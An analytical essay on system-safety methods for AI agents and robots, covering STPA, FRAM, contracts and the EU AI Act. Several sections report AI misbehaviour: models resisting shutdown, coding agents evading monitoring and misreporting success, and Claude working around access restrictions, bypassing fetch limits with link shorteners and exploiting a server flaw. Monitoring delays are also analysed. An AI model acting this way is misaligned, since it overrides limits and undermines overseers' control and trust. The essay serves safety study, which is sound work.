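The AI Act classifies many systems by their intended purpose, as the provider describes it. A general-purpose agent has no particular purpose. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, if a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses would count as part of its intended purpose and the system would be high-risk. A ban in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the banned use. For example, an assistant whose website shows it ranking job applicants would be high-risk even if its terms forbid using it for hiring decisions.

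Lawyers differ slightly on how far this rule extends. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. It warns that this may set a high bar, because many providers advertise uses such as recruitment and public-sector decisions. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes a narrower rule, under which the high-risk uses must also be reasonably foreseeable. In the draft itself, the rule applies "in particular" where those uses are reasonably foreseeable, so foreseeability looks more like the clearest case than a condition.

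Providers can handle open-ended behaviour in practice by listing what an agent isn't for, since nobody can list everything it might do. But these exclusions change only the documents, so a provider that words them carefully can sell the same agent outside the high-risk category. A customer who then uses it for hiring may take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

Human supervision doesn't affect the classification either. Another law firm, Arthur Cox, explains that under the draft, a person's involvement doesn't change what a system is for, and that human oversight is a duty for systems already classified as high-risk. This is reasonable for deciding which companies have duties, because otherwise a provider could avoid them by adding someone to click "approve". But in the middle row of the table, an engineer's approval is the only check on the agent's change before it reaches the robots.

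The rule probably wouldn't cover the manufacturer's coding agent anyway. Annex III doesn't list software maintenance among its high-risk uses, and the agent isn't a component of the robot. The planner might be a safety component, but that depends on what the planner does, regardless of who wrote its latest update.

### Capability thresholds

The Act treats general-purpose models separately from the systems built on them, and regulates the models according to their capabilities, as European Parliament Research explains. AI companies use a similar idea in safety frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, for example at helping someone build a weapon. The company tests its new models and must add safeguards to any that reach a threshold. This works much like an integrity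 level, because a single label on a component determines how much protection it needs. The label belongs to the model, so it would be the same in all three rows of the table.

Thresholds work best for dangers that a model poses in almost any setting. Someone who wants help with a weapon may need little more than a chat window, so the model's other tools matter less. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's policy had so far come into force mainly to address high-stakes misuse by people. Thresholds also help when a company replaces a model with a much more capable one, because the new model has to go through the tests even if its tools and permissions look the same.

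The change to the planner's speed wouldn't come near any threshold, because editing one number takes very little ability. A weak model with permission to update the robots could do more harm at the corner than a highly capable model without that permission.

Companies also look at deployments. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a model "with access to powerful affordances within an organization", meaning that it can act on the organisation's systems. The threat is that the model uses this power to tamper with those systems or with the organisation's decisions. Assessing this threat requires knowing what access the model has, which a capability test alone can't show.

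A model's conduct varies with the setting, which makes it harder for a company to label than the model's abilities. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six models they studied behaved worse in the evaluations than in real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was testing did, and correct and incorrect explanations shifted its results in opposite directions. The gap between evaluations and real use is fairly reassuring in this case, but a company can't assume that the next one will be in the same direction.

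### Treating the agent like a fallible employee

People are a component that nobody can fully specify, and safety engineers have long worked with them. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) applies this experience to AI agents. It contrasts two ways of handling human error. In the person approach, a company attributes the error to an individual and retrains or disciplines them. In the system approach, it assumes that people will make mistakes and designs equipment and procedures so that those mistakes do less harm. Bellay and colleagues want to keep retraining models, which is the person approach applied to AI, but add the system approach.

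They give several reasons why a well-trained agent may still do something dangerous. A small change in a task's wording can lead to a very different action. An agent also reads its own output as new input, so it may reject a forbidden action, rephrase it several times and eventually accept it. A tool can have a misleading name, as in their example of a "deliver pizza" command that fires a cannon.

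Steps that are each safe on their own can also cause harm in combination. Suppose the coding agent raises the planner's top speed to 1.8 m/s on Monday. On Thursday, in a separate task, it saves battery power by running the detector less often, which lengthens the reaction time from 0.5 to 0.7 s. The table shows the effect at the blind corner, where the robot has 2.0 m to stop.

| Changes made | Speed | Reaction time | Stopping distance | Stops within 2.0 m? |
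|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.5 m/s | 0.5 s | 1.50 m | Yes |
| Monday's only | 1.8 m/s | 0.5 s | 1.98 m | Yes |
| Thursday's only | 1.5 m/s | 0.7 s | 1.80 m | Yes |
| Both | 1.8 m/s | 0.7 s | 2.34 m | No |

An engineer who reviewed each change against the original design would be right to approve both.

Bellay and colleagues suggest controls at the points where the agent meets the rest of the system. A second agent could check the whole plan for steps that are dangerous in combination. Designers could also replace a general tool with a narrow one whose inputs an ordinary program can check. For the robot, this could be a command for setting the top speed, which would recalculate the stopping distance and reject any speed that makes it too long. The narrow tool seems more dependable, because a second agent built on the same model could easily miss the same dangers as the first. The paper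 doesn't test how well any of these controls work.

### Listing channels instead of behaviours

STPA fits the system approach because the analyst doesn't need a list of everything the agent might do. The analyst lists the channels through which the agent can act and looks for contexts in which using each one would lead to a hazard. The coding agent might only be able to change code, run commands and release updates. One unsafe control action is "the agent releases an update after which the robot can no longer stop within its clear view". The constraint is then that no update may reach the robots until something has checked the stopping distance. Like the limits on the robot's detector, this constraint applies whichever model the manufacturer uses.

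Identifying unsafe commands is harder when a single channel can do almost anything. The planner's speed command is one number, so an analyst can calculate which values are dangerous for a given view. But a command typed into a computer can start any program, delete records or contact another machine. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) treats running such commands as one control action, which it lists as unsafe when the commands go beyond the assigned task. That description is correct but too general to give an engineer much to design from.

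The analyst can make the entry more useful by dividing the channel according to what it can reach. For example, the entry can separate running commands on a test copy of the planner from running them on the computer that updates the robots. A sandbox, a closed environment that restricts which files and networks a program can use, enforces this separation. The analyst can then focus less on what the agent does inside the sandbox and more on what can leave it.

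The analysis is then only as reliable as the barrier. A very tight sandbox makes the agent useless, so engineers grant exceptions, and each one gives the agent more scope to affect the rest of the system. The agent may also have channels to the rest of the system that nobody has listed. Carlucci and colleagues cite Anthropic's concession that "models will discover unmonitored channels".

### When the agent has aims of its own

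Unlike the robot's brake, which may wear out but can't resist being applied, a capable agent might try to avoid being controlled. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) used STPA to build a table of ways people could lose control of a system containing AI. For each part of a control loop, they asked which features of AI could make that part stop working. Analysts can use the results as prompts when writing loss scenarios.

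In one entry, the operators have a switch to shut the AI down, but its goals differ from the ones its designers intended, and it obeys commands only when they don't interfere with its own goals. Other causes don't involve resistance by the AI. It may work too fast for its human controllers to follow, or a company may depend on it so heavily that nobody wants to switch it off. Barrett and colleagues stress that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still lead to a hazard.

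They also compare the problem with that of a chief executive, who controls an organisation that knows far more than any one person in it. STPA already covers such organisations, which is some reason to think it could cover capable AI. But Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that AI may differ greatly in its speed and in how widely it could deceive people, and they leave open whether STPA would work for systems much more intelligent than people.

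Barrett and colleagues' table covers only one simple arrangement, in which people control a process that contains an AI already in operation. It leaves out agents that interact with one another, AI that modifies itself, and the managers and regulators above the operators. These omissions are serious because AI companies already run agents in parallel that share code and findings. Barrett and colleagues also didn't compare their table with other methods, so it isn't clear how many of its entries an experienced analyst would have missed.

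### A coding agent inside an AI company

The study by Carlucci and colleagues, presented at a workshop in 2026, covers more of the organisation. AI companies use their own models to write internal software, sometimes including the software that trains and monitors those models. Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control in this setting as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

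The study's company is fictional but based on public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It restricts access to its models, monitors its agents, runs at least some of them in sandboxes, and normally has a person review their code before adding it to the company's codebase. The study examines what could still go wrong despite these safeguards.

Carlucci and colleagues rejected estimating probabilities because catastrophic loss of control has never happened, so there is no record from which to calculate a rate. They also rejected fault trees and FMEA, because a gradual loss of control may have no single event or broken part for the analysis to start from. Instead, they applied STECA to one company's published rules, STPA to its commands, and FRAM to its everyday work.

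### Gaps in the published rules

STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) is a method for examining a system that exists only as a description. The analyst takes a document that explains how people intend to run the system and checks, for each command, who gives it, what they are responsible for, what feedback they receive, and how they coordinate with others. AI companies don't publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from safety frameworks, risk reports and laws, including California's SB 53, which requires AI developers to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models.

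They used this document to draw up a control structure with 15 controllers and 21 control relationships, and recorded a gap wherever the sources lacked information. They then checked research, press investigations and whistleblowers' accounts for evidence of whether the company would meet each requirement in practice. Where they couldn't tell, they turned the question into a request for disclosure.

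The analysis of the document produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The sources were fairly detailed on monitoring and access controls, and most of the items there concern whether the stated measures are sufficient, for example whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of new code. The sources said much less about who is in charge. They named nobody responsible for:

- setting the policy on what the model may access
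- assessing catastrophic risk and writing the summaries that SB 53 requires
- pausing or restricting a model if confidence in it drops
- reporting incidents to the regulator

The sources also described four mechanisms that restrict or check agents' work, including sandboxes and lists of permitted commands, but they did not say who writes and updates the rules these mechanisms enforce. In the warehouse, this would be like describing a speed limiter without saying who sets the limit.

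Carlucci and colleagues found that a named safety officer can approve a temporary deployment before a full audit, but they found nobody with the matching power to scale a deployment back. This is a little overstated, because their own list of commands lets the same officer "authorise or restrict" how widely the company deploys a model. The gap seems to be only that the sources don't say who can pull back a model already in use when something starts to look wrong. That still matters a good deal, because a correct decision can be useless if it is delayed while staff find out who may act.

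Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have someone responsible without naming them in public documents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may make it easier to check whether a company has someone in charge. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code requires providers to allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and to describe the allocation in their safety frameworks. But these roles are broad, and a company could probably fill all of them without stating who may stop an agent outside working hours.

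### Stopping the agent too late

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues drew a simple control structure in which a safety team and a software engineer control the agent, and the agent changes the company's code. The table gives one unsafe example for each of the seven commands they examined.

| Controller | Command | Example of how it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Stop the agent | The engineer stops it only after it has refused several commands |
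| Engineer | Give instructions | The engineer doesn't correct an agent that is doing the task wrongly |
| Engineer | Change permissions | The engineer leaves the agent with more access than its task needs |
| Safety team | Stop the agent | The team stops it after it has already produced harmful output |
| Safety team | Replace the agent's output with a trusted model's | The team doesn't replace output that is harmful |
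| Agent | Write code | The agent writes code with a security weakness |
| Agent | Run commands | The agent runs commands that go beyond its task |

Carlucci and colleagues focus most on the safety team stopping the agent too late. In one scenario, the team correctly sees that it should act, but the company's decision procedure takes too long. In another, a warning waits in a queue before it reaches anyone. In both, every person and program may be working as intended.

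The number of actions an agent takes before anyone can respond is its equivalent of the robot's reaction distance. Carlucci and colleagues report that companies' monitoring generally happens after a session has ended, and that human review follows about 30 minutes later where a figure is available. In an invented example, an agent takes six actions a minute in a two-hour session and does something dangerous after 30 minutes. It takes another 540 actions before the session ends, and the review comes half an hour after that. By then the team can only undo the agent's changes, which other systems may already be using.

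Some of the fictional company's monitoring is faster. It blocks some risky actions immediately when agents work with little supervision, and it normally requires a person's approval for commands outside a permitted list. The late review matters for actions that get past these checks. Carlucci and colleagues propose a constraint for this review: if the agent works faster than its overseers can respond, the company must slow it down or hold its output until they catch up. This is the same solution as slowing the robot before the corner, and it has the same drawback.

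The analysis is incomplete, and Carlucci and colleagues present it as exploratory. They leave one of STPA's four categories, commands stopped too soon or applied too long, blank for all seven commands. An agent that keeps running after it has finished its task would be an obvious entry.

### Drift without a failure

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). The analyst describes a system as a set of activities, each with up to six aspects: input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. One activity's output may be another's input or control. The analyst then considers how ordinary variation, such as a hurried review or a vague instruction, could spread through these links and combine, even if no activity goes wrong by its own standards.

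Carlucci and colleagues modelled six activities. In four of them, engineers give the agent tasks, the agent writes code, reviewers accept or reject it, and monitors examine the agent's sessions. The other two are supporting activities: providing computers and setting policies. They derived four patterns from the links between the activities.

The most important hazard is probably correlated drift. The people who set policies influence all four main activities, and pressure to work faster affects every decision they make. They grant exceptions to permissions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The codebase grows while the review requirements stay the same. Each decision makes sense separately, but they all reduce safety.

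A calculation with invented numbers shows why this is dangerous. Suppose a harmful change has to get past the engineer, the reviewer and the monitor, and each independently misses 10% of such changes. All three then miss 1 in 1,000. If each becomes more lenient and misses 20%, that rises to 8 in 1,000. Someone watching only one check would see its misses double, while the company's risk increased eightfold.

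A second pattern appears suddenly, when the company switches to a new model. The agent's behaviour changes, but the monitoring is still set up for the old model. A capability threshold might help, because it makes the company test the new model, but only if somebody also adjusts the monitoring.

Carlucci and colleagues describe "codebase saturation", in which an agent's earlier work gradually becomes the standard for judging its later work. The agent reads existing code before it writes more, and after some months it has written much of that code, including many of the tests. If the warehouse agent wrongly assumes that 2.0 m/s is safe everywhere, it will write tests that accept 2.0 m/s. The next agent to work on the planner will find that top speed in both the code and the tests.

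The last pattern concerns the explanation an agent attaches to its code. A reviewer who reads "raised the speed limit to increase deliveries; all tests pass" will probably check whether that is true. Both claims are true, so a careful reviewer can confirm the whole explanation without thinking about the corner. More time wouldn't necessarily help, because the explanation has already shaped what the reviewer looks for.

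### How far to trust the study

The four patterns are plausible, but they remain hypotheses. FRAM is meant for studying work as people actually do it, and Carlucci and colleagues had only companies' public descriptions of how they intend to work. Checking for drift would require a company's internal records, such as the number and age of permission exceptions, the time from an alert to a response, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies publish summaries of such figures and show the details to an auditor in confidence, because the details could help an attacker.

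As in any STPA, the results also depend on the analysts' judgement. Carlucci and colleagues used language models for part of the work. One model generated about 250 loss scenarios, which the researchers checked, and another grouped these into 35 types. The models also suggested possible FRAM patterns. This saves time, but it may have favoured scenarios that language models readily produce. The researchers do report discarding two patterns, one because the company's safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was an ordinary software-quality problem.

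A more serious limit is that FRAM assumes everyone and everything in the system is doing its best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately tried to evade monitoring would violate this assumption. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe misreporting of success in a similar share. STPA handles such agents somewhat better. Carlucci and colleagues' loss scenarios include false feedback and an agent that acts quickly when it detects that someone is about to stop it.

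The study concludes that tests of the model alone would not have revealed any of these problems. This is almost certainly right, because such tests don't examine a company's reviewers or its rules for granting exceptions. But model-only testing is a fairly weak baseline. An ordinary security audit would also look at permissions and approval procedures, and the study doesn't show how much the three methods would add to such an audit.

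### The agent's conduct and the test set-up

A real case shows why it helps to examine the agent and its surroundings separately. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions its model Claude took on live websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact and considers these actions much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed earlier in the year.

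Part of the problem was Claude's conduct. When it met a restriction, it should have stopped or asked, but it looked for another way. That would be a fault even in a closed test with imitation websites, where it could not have affected anyone. Anthropic can try to correct this behaviour through training.

The other part was the set-up, because Anthropic had given the model a live connection to the internet, so a form submitted during a test could reach a real office. With imitation websites, the same conduct would have produced only a bad test result. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders from a badly behaved model without anyone having to predict what it will do.

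A capability threshold would not have separated these causes, because submitting a form takes no dangerous ability and the model would have the same label with or without web access. An analyst using STPA would have had to list web access as a channel. The context "when the site is real and the task is only a test" is also easy to identify, at least in hindsight.

Cutting off the agent's web access only partly solves the problem. Some of the actions happened during ordinary internal use, when staff may need the agent to use the web, and many customers want agents for that purpose. Removing access also makes the tests less like real use. Anthropic could build convincing copies of websites, but Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that an agent's behaviour on them would depend partly on the purpose it infers for the test.

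## When can labels on components be made to cover interactions?

An AI agent keeps its label when it gains web access, and the warehouse robot's planner keeps its label when someone moves a shelf. Such labels can still protect against interaction hazards, but only if the requirements behind them together rule the hazard out. Engineers can check this with one line of algebra for the robot, but the check is much harder for an agent, though sometimes possible.

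### Separate limits on a joint state

The robot is in its hazardous state whenever its stopping distance, *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), exceeds its clear view, *d*. The original example limited each quantity separately, with speed *v* at most 2.0 m/s, reaction time *t* at most 0.5 s, braking rate *a* at least 1.5 m/s² and clear view *d* at least 2.0 m. With all four at their limits, the robot needs 2.33 m to stop but has a clear view of only 2.0 m.

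The four limits form the sides of a box that contains every state the specifications allow. The safe states have a curved boundary, because the safe speed depends on the other three quantities, and part of the box lies outside that boundary. A safety label makes it more certain that the robot stays inside the box, but raising every label to the strictest level would not change the limits, so the box would still include unsafe states.

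The simplest remedy is to tighten a component's limit. If the planner's limit is 1.8 m/s, the longest stopping distance is 1.98 m, and the four separate limits rule out the hazard. No team needs to know the others' numbers, although somebody had to consider all four together to choose 1.8 m/s. The drawback, as before, is needless slowness in open aisles.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a similar point about software agents. Two agents that cannot reach a forbidden result separately may reach it together if it requires one ability from each. Suppose one of the robot manufacturer's agents can write updates but not release them, and another can release updates but not write them. Together they can write untested code and put it on the robots, which neither could do alone.

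Spera calls the counterexample deliberately minimal and says the underlying mathematics is not new. The paper also reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks had such a joint dependency, meaning a step that needed several abilities at once. That figure counts harmless steps as well as dangerous ones, so it is evidence of how agents' work is structured but provides little evidence about the risk.

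Spera concludes that a design "has no formal guarantee of system-level safety" if engineers validate its parts one by one and then combine them. This is true if the checks on each part ignore the neighbouring parts, but checks can take those parts into account.

### Contracts between components

In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component has a contract that states what it guarantees if its environment meets certain assumptions (Cimatti and Tonetta, *A Property-Based Proof System for Contract-Based Design*). *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) explains how two contracts combine. If engineers verify that component A delivers property *p* when its surroundings deliver *q*, and that component B delivers *q* when its surroundings deliver *p*, they can conclude, under certain technical conditions, that A and B deliver both properties when connected.

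For the robot, the contracts might look like this, with a speed limiter placed after the planner:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limiter | The three guarantees below | Speed never above √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at* |
| Detector and its electronics | Lighting within the tested range | The brake begins to act within 0.5 s of a person coming into view |
| Brake | A load under 200 kg and a dry floor | Deceleration of at least 1.5 m/s² |
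| Warehouse manager | Staff report every shelf they move | The map never shows a longer view than the robot really has |

The limiter calculates with a reaction time of 0.5 s, a braking rate of 1.5 m/s² and the view on the map. If the other contracts hold, the real reaction is no slower, the real braking no weaker and the real view no shorter, so the robot can stop within its clear view at every corner in the building. Labels on these four guarantees would cover the interaction. A stricter level for the brake would now add confidence in a number that the limiter actually uses. (A trained detector can offer its guarantee only for most people, perhaps 999 in 1,000, so the conclusion is no stronger than that.)

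Rushby (2001) warns in *Modular Certification* that the reasoning is circular and "potentially unsound", which is why the technical conditions matter. Suppose two robots meet at a crossing, and each has a contract to move eventually, provided the other does. Both could wait forever without breaking their contracts, so we can't conclude that they will move. The usual solution is to order the promises in time. If everything starts in a safe state, and each component keeps its promise at the next moment as long as its neighbours have kept theirs so far, then no component can be the first to break one.

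Certifiers also need to know what happens after a component fails, so Rushby asks for abnormal contracts as well as normal ones. An aircraft's thrust reverser may use data from the engine controller, but it should detect when the data stop or become corrupt and respond safely. The robot's limiter could have a second contract for a worn brake. If a brake test showed a deceleration of only 0.8 m/s², the limiter would lower the speed allowed at the blind corner from 1.81 to 1.43 m/s. Engineers must also rule out what Rushby calls a "domino effect", where one component's weakened guarantee makes a second weaken its own, which then degrades the first further. For example, slowed robots might queue in the aisles and block each other's view, which would slow them further.

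### Finding the right assumptions

Contracts like these work only if their assumptions are true and complete. The brake's contract assumes a load under 200 kg, but the table contains no guarantee that loads will stay that low. An engineer can find this gap by looking for a guarantee to match each assumption. But if the brake's supplier had not written down the load limit, the table would have looked complete and an overloaded robot could still have hit someone.

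Hazards can also bypass the interfaces that contracts describe. Rushby gives the example of Concorde, whose tyres normally affected the rest of the aircraft through mechanical forces and heat, so contracts for those interfaces would have covered strength, durability and temperature. But a disintegrating tyre could also puncture a fuel tank in the wing. The same tyre might not pose this hazard on another aircraft, so nobody could have assessed it by studying tyres alone. Rushby concludes that certifying parts separately is infeasible in general, and proposes it only for software functions that share an aircraft's computers. There, partitioning can stop a faulty program from interfering with other programs except by sending them bad data or doing its own job wrongly.

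Partitioning doesn't help with connections outside the computer. In his slides *Compositional Assurance*, Rushby gives "interaction through the plant" as an example of an overlooked interface, where the plant is the physical thing being controlled. The robot's planner and brake may never exchange a message, but the planner's choice of speed determines how much work the brake has to do.

Suppliers who work separately are even less likely to write matching contracts. In a 2011 paper, Rushby says this would take good fortune or "unusual prescience", and suggests calculating the weakest assumptions under which a component does its job. The paper demonstrates this on a self-checking pair, in which two identical processors do the same calculation and a checker raises an alarm if their answers differ. A model checker, a program that searches a design for ways to violate a requirement, looks for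 cases where a wrong answer gets through. The engineer adds an assumption to exclude each case and runs the search again.

The obvious assumption is that two faulty processors never give the same wrong answer. The search also found a case in which neither processor is faulty. The part that distributes the input sends a different wrong value to each, and both values happen to produce the same result. If the calculation squares its input, for instance, 3 and −3 both give 9. The checker receives two matching answers and passes on the error. Engineers can remove this case by making the checker compare the inputs too.

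Rushby treats finding assumptions and finding hazards as two descriptions of the same task. An event that would defeat the design is a hazard, and the claim that it won't happen is an assumption. Contracts therefore don't replace hazard analysis, because somebody has to do that analysis to write them. A model checker can help, but only with what is in the model. For example, it could not have found the danger to Concorde unless the engineers had included the fuel tank in the model.

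Researchers who prove safety properties also often leave out assumptions. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems. Safety was the most common guarantee, but sensing and perception made up only 8.5% of the assumptions by category. Assumptions about human behaviour were rarer still, partly because the survey excluded research on how people interact with such systems. The shortage of assumptions about perception is more worrying, since a robot that can't see properly may not be safe even if its controller is perfect.

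Contracts can help with learned components, which lack a full specification. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) describes work that starts from a requirement on the whole system, takes the conventional parts as given, and derives the weakest assumption about the learned part that would still ensure the system meets the requirement. For the robot's detector, the assumption would specify how quickly it must report a person at a given distance. The same assumption applies after retraining, but engineers still have to test whether the new network satisfies it.

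Another option is to build the contract from data on how the network behaves. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), researchers have used such perception contracts to prove that a car stays in its lane. The proof applies only to the conditions the contract covers, which are only some of those the car might meet.

Two teams can also agree on a contract but understand it differently. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that contracts are not enough if the meaning they depend on gets lost at the interface. The detector's team might use "clear" to mean no person is in the image, while the planner's team takes it to mean no person is nearby. At the blind corner, that misunderstanding could cause the collision.

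### System analysis first, labels second

These ideas suggest combining both approaches. Engineers first analyse the whole system, using STPA or a similar method, to find the constraints it must obey. They divide each constraint among the components as contracts with written assumptions. They then grade each guarantee by the hazard it helps prevent, and reopen the analysis when a change could affect an assumption.

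The robot's limiter, detector and brake would all get ASIL C under the car industry's scoring scheme used earlier. So would the map of sight lines, because the limiter relies on it. An analyst who went through the robot's functions one by one would probably never have labelled the map. Once it has a label, someone has to approve moving a shelf.

A draft international standard, IEC 63187, works in much the same way. According to Inge and Potiron (2024), in *System Safety for Complex and Defence Systems*, the working group set out in 2018 to adapt IEC 61508 for the defence industry. The group abandoned that plan because another sector-specific version would not have solved the problems with existing standards, including their poor handling of interactions between parts. It built on a systems engineering standard instead.

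Under the draft, a company sets safety objectives at each level of a system to control its hazards. It can meet an objective through the design or by giving safety requirements to individual elements, and those requirements become the objectives for the level below. At every level, engineers analyse how the elements interact, which may lead to new requirements at the same level, a higher one or a lower one. Each hazard, objective and requirement gets a "Measure of Importance", which is similar to an integrity level.

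A label assigned this way can cover an interaction because it starts with the hazard. But the standard leaves customers and suppliers to agree on a scale. A brake supplier with ten customers could face ten schemes, and would lose much of the convenience of a label like "ASIL B". Inge and Potiron accept that people will need to see workable schemes before they adopt the standard.

They hoped for publication in early 2026. National committees finished voting on the draft, IEC's *Systems engineering* (2025), on 28 November 2025. IEC does not appear to have published a final version, and the German edition of August 2026, DIN's *Systems engineering* (2026), is still a draft. The draft's title refers to "complex systems in defence programmes". A warehouse company could also use the procedure, but the standard is voluntary, even for defence suppliers, unless a contract requires it.

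SAE J3187, a recommended practice for applying STPA, covers the first part of the procedure, the system analysis. SAE issued it for vehicles in February 2022. The current version, SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), extends it to any industry. An appendix from September 2023 applies STPA to the safety of the intended functionality, the subject of ISO 21448. For the grading step, an STPA guide from VTT, a Finnish research institute, ranks the results with a risk priority number. FMEA uses the same kind of score, so the ranking may depend on similar guesses about likelihood.

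Contracts also help engineers decide how much work to redo after a change:

| Change to the robot | What it affects | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| A new brake with the same contract | Nothing outside the brake | Test the brake |
| A retrained detector | Possibly the detector's guarantee | Repeat the detector's tests |
| Loads of up to 300 kg | An assumption in the brake's contract | Measure the braking again and update the limiter |
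| A coding agent that may release updates | The unwritten assumption that only engineers change the limiter | Reopen the system analysis |

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* supports the first two rows, arguing that a company may not need to verify the whole system again if an updated component meets the same contracts and its outputs keep their meaning. The last row is different because the agent's new permission adds a controller that the original analysis didn't include. Comparing contracts wouldn't reveal this, so a sensible rule is to reopen the analysis whenever a new tool or permission adds a line to the control structure. A new model should also trigger a review, even if it adds no lines, because safeguards designed around the old model's behaviour may not suit it.

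### Does safety belong to the model?

Several researchers argue that AI developers and regulators focus too much on models. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies Leveson's work to AI and concludes that a well-performing model is neither sufficient for safety nor always necessary. The earlier examples of the blind corner and the guard show that both points hold for the robot.

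*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case. It treats component tests as necessary but not sufficient. It also argues that a large model is not really one component, because it combines many parts, inputs and human decisions that can interact. One of its main examples is Chernobyl, where Kroll, Smart and colleagues say investigators found no specific component failure and no departure from procedure. That reading is contentious, and Perrow's exclusion of Chernobyl from his normal accidents also calls it into question. The robot's algebra is enough to establish the general argument without this example.

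Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give a case where the model lacks the information it would need to prevent harm. A phishing email can look like an ordinary message about a deadline, with a link. The harmful part is the web page it links to, which the model writing the email never sees. So no guarantee about the text alone could prevent the harm, unless the model refused to write any emails.

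Narayanan and Kapoor mainly discuss misuse and say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also accept exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. In a reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The two positions are fairly close, despite the papers' titles.

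The harder disagreement is about how much work it takes to analyse whole systems. A developer can test a model once, but if 10,000 products use it, somebody would have to analyse 10,000 systems. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people believe in model-level safety because it would be convenient for everyone. Companies would know when they could release a model, and courts would know whom to hold liable. Kroll and colleagues similarly say that component measures persist partly because they are easy to quantify.

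Convenience is a legitimate concern for a regulator, however. A legal test has to be cheap to apply, and it should give two companies with the same product the same result. It also has to work before anyone has done a full analysis, because the result determines who must do one. A test that requires analysing the whole system doesn't meet these conditions.

A better screening question might be whether any output the component is allowed to produce can change what a dangerous machine does. A developer could answer this from a diagram of the connections, without having to imagine any accidents. The robot's planner would qualify, even with a 2.0 m/s limiter. Many harmless components would qualify too, which EU legislators were trying to avoid when they narrowed the AI Act's test. The screen would be tolerable only if it led to a short system analysis, with strict duties reserved for components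 to which the analysis assigns a constraint. One analysis can cover all the components of a machine, so the cost wouldn't rise in proportion to their number.

### Contracts for open-ended components

A contract needs assumptions that stay true, and few do for an agent that can write and run its own programs. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm can predict, for every such agent, whether it will run a given dangerous program or one that behaves identically. The proof uses an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs the dangerous one. Predicting what this agent will do requires predicting whether the harmless program finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can do that. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, the question is answerable in principle,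 but answering it could still take impractically long.

The theorem rules out a method that can verify every agent. Engineers may still be able to verify particular agents, especially simple ones, but "the agent will never run anything harmful" is a poor assumption to write into a contract.

Rushby's 2001 paper notes that engineers can sometimes show that a component is safe without any assumptions about its neighbours, even if they behave maliciously. The robot's limiter is close to this, because it makes no assumptions about the planner. Whatever speed the planner requests, the limiter compares one number with the result of a formula. It doesn't have to predict what the planner, or an agent that rewrites the planner, will do next, so Franco and Gershenson's result is no obstacle.

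The contract then depends on what the agent can access. The manufacturer's coding agent must be unable to change the limiter or bypass it to control the motor. It must also be unable to edit the map of sight lines or the stored braking rate, because a limiter with a false map would approve 2.0 m/s at the blind corner. Engineers can check these permissions for a particular set-up. The assumption that the agent lacks this access is more stable than a prediction of its behaviour, but it isn't permanent, since a more capable model may find a way around a barrier that stopped its predecessor.

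This approach works only if a program can check the agent's output without understanding it. Advice is harder to check this way than a speed. If an engineer asks the agent whether 2.0 m/s is safe throughout the warehouse and the agent says yes, no simple formula can test that answer. The company could still write a contract requiring the engineer to calculate the stopping distance where the view is shortest before changing the limit, whatever the agent advised.
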